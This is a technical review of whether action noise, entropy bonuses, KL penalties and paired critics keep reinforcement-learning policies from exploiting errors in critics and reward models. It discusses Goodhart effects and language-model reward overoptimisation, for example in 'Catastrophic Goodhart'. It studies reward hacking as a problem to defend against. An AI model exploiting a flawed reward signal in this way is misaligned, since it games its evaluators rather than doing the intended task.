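Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples relies on the same arithmetic. With $n$ inputs and weights of size $m$, a random change of $\epsilon$ to each input typically moves a linear output by $\epsilon m\sqrt n$, while their one-step attack moves it by $\epsilon mn$. With 1,000 inputs, the attack moves the output about 32 times as far as the random change does.

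Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are linear enough for this to matter, partly because designers choose nearly linear units that are easy to train. They cited the success of simple attacks as evidence. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the examples from their one-step attack, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Rotating the input slightly towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples.

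*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The paper located the boundaries of these regions along the line from an image to its adversarial version. This line crossed many regions, and crossed them more often than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that the linear account's basic assumption is false.

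The measurement is good evidence against exact linearity near a picture, but an error can survive noise without being exactly linear, as long as its slope keeps a consistent direction on average over the noisy actions. Noise can even make a staircase-shaped error easier for the policy to climb, because blurring turns the staircase into a ramp, just as it gave a slope to the single step that Suh and colleagues used.

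Action noise can also fail to remove curved errors. If the undeserved reward forms a broad parabolic hill with curvature $c$, noise lowers the whole hill by $\tfrac12c\sigma^2$ in each dimension but leaves the slope at every mean action unchanged. The policy scores slightly lower but still moves toward the same wrong action.

A reward model that overrates long answers probably has an error too broad for action noise to remove. Sampling makes some answers longer and some shorter, but the average score still rises with the average length.

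### Small errors with steep slopes

Action noise is most useful against errors that are small in value but steep. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) point out in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* that a critic can match every value in a finite data set exactly and have arbitrary slopes at those points. DDPG uses these slopes to update the policy, although the critic is trained to match values. For example, a ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.01 hardly affects the critic's accuracy, but it can change the slope by as much as 6.3. Averaging the critic over action noise with $\sigma=0.1$ removes the ripple.

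Saglam and Kalogerias estimate the slope by comparing the critic's score at the mean action with its score at a noisy one. Let $e$ be the critic's root-mean-square error over the noisy actions, and let $G$ limit how fast the true slope changes with the action. The difference between their policy gradient and the true gradient for a deterministic policy is then at most

$$\frac{B\sqrt d}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}+G\sigma\right),$$

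where $B$ limits how strongly the action responds to the policy's weights and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first term is the harm that the critic's errors can do, and it falls as the noise grows. The second is the distortion that blurring causes in the true values. The bound is smallest at $\sigma=\sqrt{e/G}$, which is 0.1 for $e=0.01$ and $G=1$.

More noise does not lower the bound when the critic's error is linear in the action. If the error is zero at the mean action and grows with slope $g$ along one direction, its root-mean-square size over the noisy actions is $e = \sigma\lVert g\rVert$. The ratio $e/\sigma$ is then $\lVert g\rVert$ at any noise scale, so more noise only increases the second term.

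In an experiment on six simulated robots, Saglam and Kalogerias changed only the policy gradient in TD3, a two-critic successor to DDPG. On the Ant robot, the average final reward rose from 4,225 to 5,285. In statistical tests, the new method did better on three of the six robots, and there was no clear difference on the others.

In preliminary runs, noise scales of 0.1 and 0.125 worked about equally well, but results got worse as the scale fell towards 0.025. This is what the $e/\sigma$ term would predict. However, the same number also set the exploration noise, so the smaller values may have done worse because the robots tried fewer actions.

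When Saglam and Kalogerias disturbed the rewards, their method slowed down noticeably, while the final performance of TD3 and soft actor-critic hardly changed. They explain that the disturbance directly affects the critic's values, which their method uses instead of slopes. The method still reached higher rewards over time, but it remained sensitive to bad reward data despite the smoothing.

### Critics that have to learn a step

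True returns can also jump abruptly between nearby actions, and a critic may fit these jumps badly. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, trained DDPG on a toy task that gave a reward of 1 for actions in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 for all others. The critic's scores varied irregularly across the action range, and its slopes were noisy.

The proposed remedy, Soft DDPG, averages the next action's score in the critic's training target over noisy versions of that action, so the critic learns the values of a policy that keeps acting with noise. (TD3 also adds noise to its targets, as a heuristic.) Soft DDPG's policy update compares the critic's scores at noisy actions and never uses the critic's gradient.

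Na and Lee compared Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated control tasks, using both each task's usual smooth reward and one that changes in steps. In the stepped version of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the reward was constant within each band of forward speed. They ran every combination five times. Soft DDPG had the higher average on six of the seven stepped tasks, but on only two of the smooth ones.

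Some of these wins are less convincing than others. On stepped HalfCheetah, Soft DDPG averaged 1,698 and DDPG 1,599, with standard deviations of more than 200. On the smooth double pendulum, Soft DDPG scored 9,343 and DDPG only 280, which suggests that DDPG had barely learned the task. Na and Lee also chose the noise scale by testing five settings on Ant, one of Soft DDPG's two wins with smooth rewards. A scale of 0.2 worked best. Performance collapsed at 0.001, and at 0.5 the blur distorted the values too much.

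Humanoid, which has the most action dimensions of the seven, went badly with both kinds of reward. Soft DDPG scored 144 against 580 with steps, and 438 against 2,496 without. Na and Lee's theory gives a possible reason. They show that smoothing changes the critic's target values by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L\,\sigma\sqrt d}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the values change with the action. With 17 action dimensions, the limit is about four times as large as with one, if everything else is equal. The bound also assumes that the reward has no jumps, so it does not cover the stepped tasks, where the method did best.

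The experiment changed both the critic's targets and the policy update, so the gains on stepped rewards may not all come from smoothing. The steps were also part of the true reward in these tasks, so Soft DDPG's success shows that noise can help a critic guide a policy across real steps, but provides little evidence about whether noise removes false peaks.

### Real peaks disappear as well

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, measured how noise affects the true return. They trained policies on three simulated robots with fixed noise scales and no learned critic, then tested them without noise. On Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, policies trained with more noise reached 2 to 8 times the reward of policies trained at $\sigma=0.1$. For these two robots, the best learning rate was also ten times as high at $\sigma=1$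 as at $\sigma=0.1$.

To find out why, they took a poor Hopper policy and changed its weights slightly in many random directions. Without noise, the return curved downwards in about 85% of the directions, as it would near a local peak. With action noise of $\sigma=1$, nearly all the curvature was too small to detect. In one direction, the noisy return rose all the way from the poor policy to a good one.

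More action noise can also make score-function gradients less variable, so Ahmed and colleagues used large batches to reduce that effect. They then studied a small grid world where they could compute the gradient exactly. About a quarter of the starting points led to the worse of two rewards, but none did when they added an entropy bonus and gradually withdrew it. Noisy gradients therefore could not have been the whole problem in the grid world.

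On HalfCheetah, however, noise had almost no effect on the curvature or the final reward. The same noise scale can remove a lot of detail from one robot's true return and very little from another's.

Noise did more good than harm in those experiments because the peaks it removed were poor solutions. Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of too much noise by training a Hopper to stand upright, with five runs at each noise scale of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Training worked at 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. They attribute the failure at 0.005 to a return that is jagged at every scale, because tiny changes in the robot's motion grow quickly. Score-function gradients also get noisier as $\sigma$ shrinks, which may have contributed. Training failed at 5 because the noise had smoothed away the solution.

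They argue that no choice of noise avoids this trade-off. The uncertainty principle, best known from quantum physics, implies that a function and its frequency spectrum cannot both be narrow. Narrow noise therefore keeps the scores close to the originals but lets fast ripples through, and noise wide enough to block the ripples also changes the scores.

In the last experiment by Wang and colleagues, the correct solution was a spike. A simulated drone with two propellers had to balance, which requires almost exactly equal thrust on both sides because a small difference tips it over. They calculated the optimal policy with a standard method from control theory and started training from it, but the return dropped after one round and never recovered. A filter that works by width would also remove an error of the same shape.

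## Does an entropy bonus make a policy robust to errors in its reward?

An entropy bonus makes a policy robust to some errors in its reward. Maximising the reward plus the bonus gives the same policy as maximising the reward against an adversary who lowers the reward of the actions the policy takes most often. Several theorems state this equivalence precisely. But the temperature (the weight on the bonus) limits how much the adversary can lower the reward. At a low temperature, a large overestimate of the reward for a few actions exceeds that limit, and the policy concentrates on those actions. A temperature high enough to prevent this can leave the policy acting almost at random.

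### The bonus as a game

Consider one decision with $n$ possible actions, where the evaluator gives action $a$ the score $r(a)$. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives every action the probability $1/n$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy is from $u$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert u)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{u(a)}$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert u)$ of a policy $\pi$ from the uniform policy $u$ over $n$ actions is zero if $\pi$ chooses uniformly at random and $\log n$ if it always picks the same action. The policy's entropy is $\log n$ minus this divergence, so an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ equals a constant, $\alpha\log n$, minus a penalty of $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert u)$ for departing from uniform choice. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so we can leave it out for now.

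Let an adversary look at the policy and then subtract an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the score of each action, within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim u}\big[e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\big]\le 1$$

If the adversary changes nothing, the average is exactly 1, so lowering one action's score means raising another's. Because of the exponential, one large reduction raises the average much more than several small ones do.

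The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. This limits what the adversary can take:

$$\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert u)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{u\,e^{\Delta/\alpha}}{\pi}\Big]\le\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{u\,e^{\Delta/\alpha}}{\pi}\Big]\le\log\mathbb{E}_u\big[e^{\Delta/\alpha}\big]\le0$$

The policy's average loss is therefore at most $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert u)$. The adversary can inflict exactly that loss by choosing $\Delta=\alpha\log(\pi/u)$, which uses up the whole budget. It follows that

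$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert u)=\min_\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta].$$

The left side is the objective with the entropy bonus, apart from the constant. The right side is the average reward after the worst change that the budget allows. This is an example of *convex duality*, which rewrites a convex penalty as the maximum of a family of linear functions. Here the penalty is the divergence, and each possible $\Delta$ gives one linear function of the policy.

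The worst-case reward is

$$r'(a)=r(a)-\alpha\log\pi(a)-\alpha\log n,$$

so the adversary lowers the reward of any action that the policy takes more often than chance would. The policy that does best in this game is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. Against it, the adversary's changes make every action equally good, and the policy cannot gain by moving probability from one action to another.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, use an example with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, the best policy takes the first action 73% of the time. An adversary that can change the rewards then lowers the first by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so the policy gets 1.62 whichever action it takes. If the policy always took the first action, the adversary could lower its reward to 1.31. Choosing by a fair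 coin toss would guarantee 1.5, which is still less than 1.62.

### Which rewards the theorems cover

The same argument extends to sequences of decisions. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2019 that, at a temperature of 1, a policy's expected reward plus its entropy equals the lowest reward it would get from any function of the form $r(s,a)-\log q(a\mid s)$, where $q$ can be any policy. In their small experiment on ten problems, each with five actions whose rewards the learner observed with noise, learning with the entropy bonus reached the best possible worst-case reward. Fictitious play, an older method for solving such games, failed unless it was also given the rewards of the actions it had not chosen.

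*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) generalised the result to any concave objective, which covers other kinds of entropy and some forms of imitation learning. The adversary may choose any bounded reward but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original. For SAC, the penalty rises exponentially with the size of a reduction in reward, and it depends on the state where the changes are penalised most. The paper also proved that the policy trained with the bonus is optimal for the worst-case reward when no bonus is added.

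Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, described a set of rewards that depends on the policy. The adversary's changes to the reward only have to stay within a limit on average over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can make small changes in some states and large ones in others. They also extended the guarantee to changes in how the environment responds to actions, but this requires training the policy on a more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original one.

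*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives the form derived above, with a separate budget in every state. If the differences between the true and learned rewards stay within these budgets, the policy's true return is at least its learned return minus the penalty.

| Work | Changes to the reward that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine, 2019 | Adding $-\log q(a\mid s)$, for any policy $q$ |
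| Husain and colleagues | Any bounded reward, at an exponentially rising price |
| Eysenbach and Levine, 2021 | Reductions within a limit on average over the states visited |
| Brekelmans and colleagues | In every state, an average of $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$ under the reference policy of at most 1 |

Brekelmans and colleagues also explain why the constant $\alpha\log n$ matters. It has no effect on training, but it changes what the guarantee means. Without it, the 2019 theorem gives both actions in the two-action example a worst-case reward of 2.31, which is higher than either original reward. When the actions are discrete, the worst case in that theorem never lowers any reward, so the theorem shows robustness only to reward increases. Measuring the policy against the uniform distribution fixes this problem and removes an earlier paradox in which a larger bonus seemed to make policies less robust.

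They illustrate the corrected version with a grid world, where an agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving onto it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A larger entropy bonus makes the policy robust to larger reductions in reward, but it also lowers the value that the theorem guarantees.

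### What the robustness experiments tested

In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. They scored each finished policy on its worst-case reward, $r-\log\pi$, and only the method with an entropy bonus did well. But the average of $r-\log\pi$ over a policy's own actions is its expected reward plus its entropy, which is what that method maximised in training. The test therefore confirms that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of robustness to the errors a real critic or reward model would make.

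Their tests of physical changes are more demanding. In one task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the hole position where each policy performed worst. When they could move the hole by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. Both failed when the shifts were larger. In another task, they moved a puck while the policy was pushing it. Only the policy with the largest bonus could handle large displacements, and they stress that robustness requires a fairly high temperature.

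They also compared the bonus with ordinary noise in a navigation task. The policy trained with the bonus moved precisely near costly areas and varied its route where it had room, so it often got round an obstacle they added later. Fixed noise also helped an ordinary policy get round the obstacle, but sometimes sent it into the costly areas. Varying behaviour wherever the reward allows prepares a policy well for a new obstacle, but in all these tasks the reward during training was correct. If the evaluator is flawed, its scores still determine where the policy varies its behaviour and where it becomes precise.

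Another argument, from Eysenbach and Levine (2019), does deal with a reward that people are unsure about. They consider an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds, such as a doctor who prescribes one treatment after another until the patient recovers. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1, and the agent chooses a jar afresh on each try. If it always looks in the left jar, it will never find a cookie that is in the right one. The expected number of tries is lowest when the agent chooses the jars in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, or 75% and 25% of the time. It then needs 1.6 tries on average, compared with 2 if it chooses by a fair coin toss.

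An entropy bonus produces exactly this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. The randomness protects the agent from a mistaken belief, but only because the agent finds out after each try whether it has really succeeded. A policy exploiting a frozen reward model gets no such information.

### A bound on the undeserved reward

Write $e(a)$ for the amount by which the evaluator overrates an action. The true reward is then $r-e$, and the error takes the place of the adversary's $\Delta$. If the evaluator overrates some actions and underrates none, the average of $e^{e/\alpha}$ is always more than 1, and the error is outside the budget. The inequality from the first derivation still gives a limit, because it holds for any $\Delta$ until its last step:

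$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert u)+\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_u\big[e^{e/\alpha}\big]$$

The left side is the average undeserved reward the policy collects. The first term on the right grows as the policy moves away from choosing actions uniformly at random. The second term depends only on the evaluator and the temperature, and measures how much the evaluator overrates uniformly random actions.

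Suppose the evaluator overrates 1% of the actions by 10 points. The second term is then about 5.4 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.3 at a temperature of 5. An error of height $h$ on a share $p$ of the actions starts to matter when $h$ is larger than about $\alpha\log(1/p)$. For a share of 1%, this threshold is 4.6 times the temperature.

This is the strongest case for the bonus. If a designer knows only that the second term is at most some number $c$, no policy guarantees a higher true reward than the one proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, whatever the value of $c$. But to use this result, the designer has to know how large and how common the errors are compared with the temperature. SAC usually adjusts its temperature to reach a target entropy rather than to match the errors.

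Even when an error is within the budget, the random policy may not do better than a deterministic one. In a 2021 example from Eysenbach and Levine, the learned reward is the negative squared distance between the action and a target, with actions from −10 to 10. The true reward has a target displaced by $d$ and a penalty half as steep. With a uniform reference and a temperature of 1, the budget covers displacements of up to 1.44. At that displacement, the policy trained with the bonus gets an average true reward of −1.29, while a deterministic policy aimed at the wrong target gets −1.04. The theorem protects against the worst reward in the set, but in this case the noise only lowers the average reward.

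The bound also applies to a critic's errors in any single state, because SAC chooses its policy in each state to maximize the critic's score plus the entropy bonus. It does not cover how errors spread between states as the critic learns from its own estimates. It also does not protect a policy that samples actions during training but afterwards takes only its most probable action. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many papers evaluate policies trained with an entropy bonus this way.

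### The spike with an entropy bonus

In the earlier example, actions range from 0 to 10. A good region of length 2 deserves its score of 2, but the evaluator also gives a score of 10 to a spike of length 0.1 whose actions are worth nothing. Fixed noise of width 1 or 2 made the good region score higher than the spike. With an entropy bonus and no restriction on the policy's shape, the best policy weights each region by its length times $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the region's score and $\alpha$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the spike's weight is $0.1\times e^5=14.8$, the good region's is $2\times e=5.4$, and the remaining 7.9 units of length have a weight of 7.9.

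The table shows how the policy divides its time. The last column is the true reward that the bound guarantees.

| Temperature | Time on the spike | Time in the good region | Average true reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 53% | 19% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 6% | 26% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Pure chance | 1% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but at a temperature of 1 it guarantees almost nothing. At 5 the policy mostly avoids the spike, but it earns only a quarter of the 2 points of true reward available, slightly more than pure chance would. The best temperature is about 3.3, and even then the policy spends only 27% of its time in the good region. The high temperature would lower the true reward even if the evaluator were perfect. With the spike removed, a policy at a temperature of 5 would still spend only 27% of its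 time in the good region.

Narrowing a reward error reduces its influence much less under an entropy bonus than under fixed noise, because the policy can concentrate on the error. With noise of width 1, a spike adds its height times its length to the average score, so a spike that is 100 times narrower must be 100 times taller to add as much. With the bonus, the spike's weight is its length times $e^{h/\alpha}$, where $h$ is its height and $\alpha$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a spike that is 100 times narrower needs only 9.2 more points of height to keep the same weight.

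The effect of the bonus also doesn't depend on where the overrated actions are. If the single spike were split into many thin slivers with the same total length, spread evenly over the range, the best policy with a bonus would spend just as much time on them. But fixed noise of width 1 would collect only a tenth as much undeserved reward as it could from the spike, because no stretch of length 1 would contain more than a tenth of the slivers.

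SAC's usual policy has a single peak and cannot divide its time freely among separate regions. A simple stand-in is a policy that spreads its actions evenly over one window and chooses the window's position and width $L$. Its entropy is $\log L$. The three natural choices have these objectives:

$$\text{spike: }10+\alpha\log0.1\qquad\text{good region: }2+\alpha\log2\qquad\text{whole range: }0.5+\alpha\log10$$

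At low temperatures the spike is the best window. Near $\alpha=2.06$ the best window jumps to the whole range. The good region is never best, because it beats the spike only above a temperature of about 2.67 and beats the whole range only below about 0.93. In practice, gradient training may not move from the spike to the whole range, because the windows between them have lower objectives near $\alpha=2.06$.

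An entropy bonus can still protect against a smaller error. If the spike in the example scored 3 instead of 10, the good region would be the best window at any temperature between about 0.33 and 0.98. Below that range the spike would be best, and above it the whole range of actions would be. Within it, the bonus is large enough to outweigh the error's small advantage in score but too small to outweigh the difference between good and ordinary actions.

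### A pretrained model in place of pure chance

For a language model, pure chance is a poor reference, because almost every random string of words is gibberish. The usual recipe therefore penalises the policy for moving away from the initial model, $\pi_0$. Putting $\pi_0$ in place of $u$ leaves every step of the derivation intact. The best policy becomes proportional to $\pi_0e^{r/\alpha}$, and the bound becomes

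$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)+\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{e/\alpha}\big].$$

The errors that matter most are now on outputs that the initial model might plausibly write. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in a billion by 10 points. At a temperature of 1, the last term is about 0.00002. At 0.4 it is about 1.7, because the threshold $\alpha\log(1/p)$ has fallen below the 10-point error.

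The penalty is much weaker against an error that affects many answers. If the initial model writes long answers half the time and the reward model overrates each one by 1 point, a policy can switch entirely to long answers with a divergence of only $\log 2$, which gives a penalty of 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The bound is useless if the average of $e^{e/\alpha}$ is infinite. This happens at every temperature when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty itself then fails. For any average score, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence.

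Their proof constructs a policy that makes very rare, hugely overrated outputs slightly more common. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the initial model. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 points to the average score, at a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of $e^{-t}$, gaining 10 points this way would require a divergence of about 10, however large $t$ was.

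If the true quality of outputs is not heavy-tailed, a policy whose divergence from the initial model approaches zero also approaches that model's true quality, even though its score can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They add that training may not find such a policy, since policies with a large divergence can also score very highly. A bounded reward prevents the problem, but clipping the reward has a drawback where rare, extreme outcomes matter, as in share trading.

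They also have a positive result for errors that are independent of true quality and have lighter tails. Write the score as true quality $V$ plus error $X$. The weight that the best policy gives an output then splits into two factors:

$$e^{(V+X)/\alpha}=e^{V/\alpha}\,e^{X/\alpha}$$

Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor does not affect the distribution of quality. The policy reaches the same average quality as if it had trained on $V$ alone, provided both factors have finite averages. An exponential tail fails this condition at low temperatures, so the argument is safest for tails thinner than exponential.

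Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35, and it would raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results give no sign that either model had the heavy tails the theorem requires. However, a stronger search might find sequences that the model overrates more, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

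Light tails do not make a reward model safe, because its errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 get an extra random error with a variance of 4 and a mean of zero, and the evaluator scores all others correctly. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it approaches 1. (They give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs the better ones pass the threshold more often.)

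A KL penalty does not fix this. At a temperature of 0.5, a policy trained on true quality would average 2 in this example, while one trained on the flawed score averages about 0.5. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this general kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments with language models found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models they themselves tested seem to have light tails.

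### True reward as the randomness is withdrawn

If randomness limits exploitation, true reward should sometimes fall as a policy becomes less random. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial environments that included grids, trees and randomly generated tasks. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make flawed rewards at increasing distances from the true one. For each flawed reward, they computed policies at many levels of randomness, both with an entropy bonus and by choosing actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the exact return of each action under the best policy.

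As the temperature fell, the policy's score on the flawed reward rose. True reward usually either rose throughout or rose and then fell. True reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 results.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The possible policies form a many-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners, and each reward increases in a fixed direction. If the angle between the true and flawed rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the flawed reward's direction also improves the true reward. But once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face to keep improving the flawed reward, and this may lower the true reward. They use this geometry to derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids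 the fall.

In the spike example, too, true reward rises and then falls as the policy becomes less random. Acting purely at random earns 0.40 of true reward, a temperature of 3.3 earns 0.54, and a temperature of 1 earns 0.01. But in the other four-fifths of the results from Karwowski and colleagues, the least random policy earned at least as much true reward as any more random one, so an entropy bonus would have brought no gain. The 19.3% also counts every fall, however small. And they drew the flaws in their rewards at random, whereas the flaws of a trained critic or reward model depend on its data and its network, so the share could be quite different in practice.

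## What do experiments with learned critics show?

In experiments with learned critics, action noise plays a modest role. A random policy makes training steadier on a hard task, but SAC still uses a second critic to counter overestimation. SAC can fail completely when it trains on a fixed data set, where no new experience corrects the critic. The entropy bonus seems to help mostly in the policy update, and it can mislead the policy when it is also included in the critic's scores.

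### Steadier training, and then the noise comes off

Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with a deterministic variant on a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. The variant also had two critics, but it had no entropy bonus, and its policy output a single action for each state. It added fixed-size noise only while gathering data. They ran each version five times with different random seeds. The SAC runs gave similar results, while the deterministic runs varied widely.

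On all the other tasks in the paper, the deterministic variant did about as well as SAC. The two versions also differed in several ways at once, including the bonus, the exploration noise and an extra network that SAC used to estimate the value of states. The steadier training may therefore come from better exploration rather than from a smoother critic. A second experiment also suggests that exploration matters. On Ant, the researchers multiplied the rewards by different factors, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by those factors. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution, which the researchers attribute to a lack of exploration.

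They also found that the finished Ant policy generally earned more when it took its mean action than when it sampled. This is mildly reassuring about turning off sampling after training, because the return should have fallen if the mean had settled on a narrow false peak in the critic.

But the policy almost never tries its mean action during training. In Ant, which has eight action dimensions, the chance that a Gaussian sample lands within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean in all eight is less than two in a billion. The critic's score for the mean action is therefore an estimate from the actions around it, and a narrow error there could survive training because there are no data to correct it. A policy that will run without noise should be tested without it.

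### Why a random policy still overestimates

The critic's errors become a bias because the policy favors actions that the critic overrates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's score for each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that the same thing happens when a policy climbs the critic's gradient. Take a small step from the current action along the critic's slope, reaching $a_Q$, and an equally long step along the slope of the true return $Q^\pi$, reaching $a_*$. Then, on average over states,

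$$Q(s,a_Q)\;\ge\;Q(s,a_*)\;\ge\;Q^\pi(s,a_*)\;\ge\;Q^\pi(s,a_Q).$$

The first inequality holds because $a_Q$ is reached by steepest ascent on the critic, and the last because $a_*$ is reached by steepest ascent on the true return. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underestimate $a_*$. Together they imply that the critic overestimates $a_Q$, the action the policy moves to.

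The proof concerns deterministic policies, but averaging both functions over action noise leaves the argument intact, because SAC's mean climbs the smoothed critic in the same way. Randomness would remove the bias only if the policy ignored the critic. Suppose a state offers a great many equally good actions, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$. A policy that chooses uniformly collects an average error of zero. SAC's ideal policy weights each action by $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature, and it collects

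$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\exp(e/\alpha)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(e/\alpha)\big]}=\frac{s^2}{\alpha}.$$

With $s=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the average overestimate is 0.2. A higher temperature reduces the overestimate but never removes it. The overestimate also accumulates from state to state. If every step adds 0.2, the total can grow to about 20 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, and compared the critic's average score over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 real episodes. The critic clearly overestimated the return on both.

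Fujimoto and colleagues ran a further test on Hopper to separate the critic's own instability from the effect of the policy. The critic's training targets normally come from a slowly updated copy of the network. The researchers updated this copy faster or removed it. When they held the policy fixed, the critic's scores settled at similar values regardless of the update speed. When the policy could learn from the critic, fast updates made the scores diverge. The policy shifted toward actions that the critic overrated, and this shift raised the critic's targets further.

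### What the second critic does

SAC's two-critic remedy comes from Fujimoto and colleagues, who call it *clipped double Q-learning*. The lower score goes into the training target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the policy's action there. In the ten-action example, picking the action with the highest $Q_1$ score and recording the lower of its two scores gives an average error of −0.05 instead of 1.54. Fujimoto and colleagues accept a small underestimate because a policy avoids underrated actions, so underestimates do not spread the way overestimates do.

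SAC uses the lower of the two critics' scores in the policy update as well as in the training target, so training pushes the policy toward actions that both critics overrate. If the policy chose whichever of the ten actions had the highest lower score, the average error would be 0.67, less than half the single-critic figure. Real critics share their training data and targets, so their errors overlap and the second critic helps less than in this example.

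A second critic makes an exploit less valuable under the objective without any action noise. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn even the 21-dimensional humanoid task with a single critic, but that two critics made training significantly faster, especially on harder tasks.

An early comparison seems to show how much a random policy needs the minimum of two critics. On Ant, Fujimoto and colleagues' own algorithm, TD3, scored 4,372 points with a deterministic policy and two critics. SAC, which has a random policy, scored 655 in a version that did not yet take the minimum of two critics in its value update. The test was unfair because they gave SAC one update per step, while its designers had used four. They report that a later version of SAC with the minimum was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

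### Narrow peaks and noisy targets

TD3 also uses randomness against the critic's errors. Fujimoto and colleagues worried that a deterministic policy can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic. Their *target policy smoothing* adds noise to the next action when it computes the critic's target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i\big(s',\mu(s')+\varepsilon\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,0.2^2),-0.5,0.5\big)$$

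The policy stays deterministic, and its update still follows the unsmoothed slope of the first critic, so the policy can settle on a narrow false peak in the current state. The noise limits how much of that peak's height passes back to earlier states. Suppose the peak overstates the value by 10 across a strip of actions 0.02 wide, and the policy's action is at the centre of the strip. The noisy action lands in the strip about 4% of the time, so the target for the previous action rises by about 0.4 before discounting, instead of 10.

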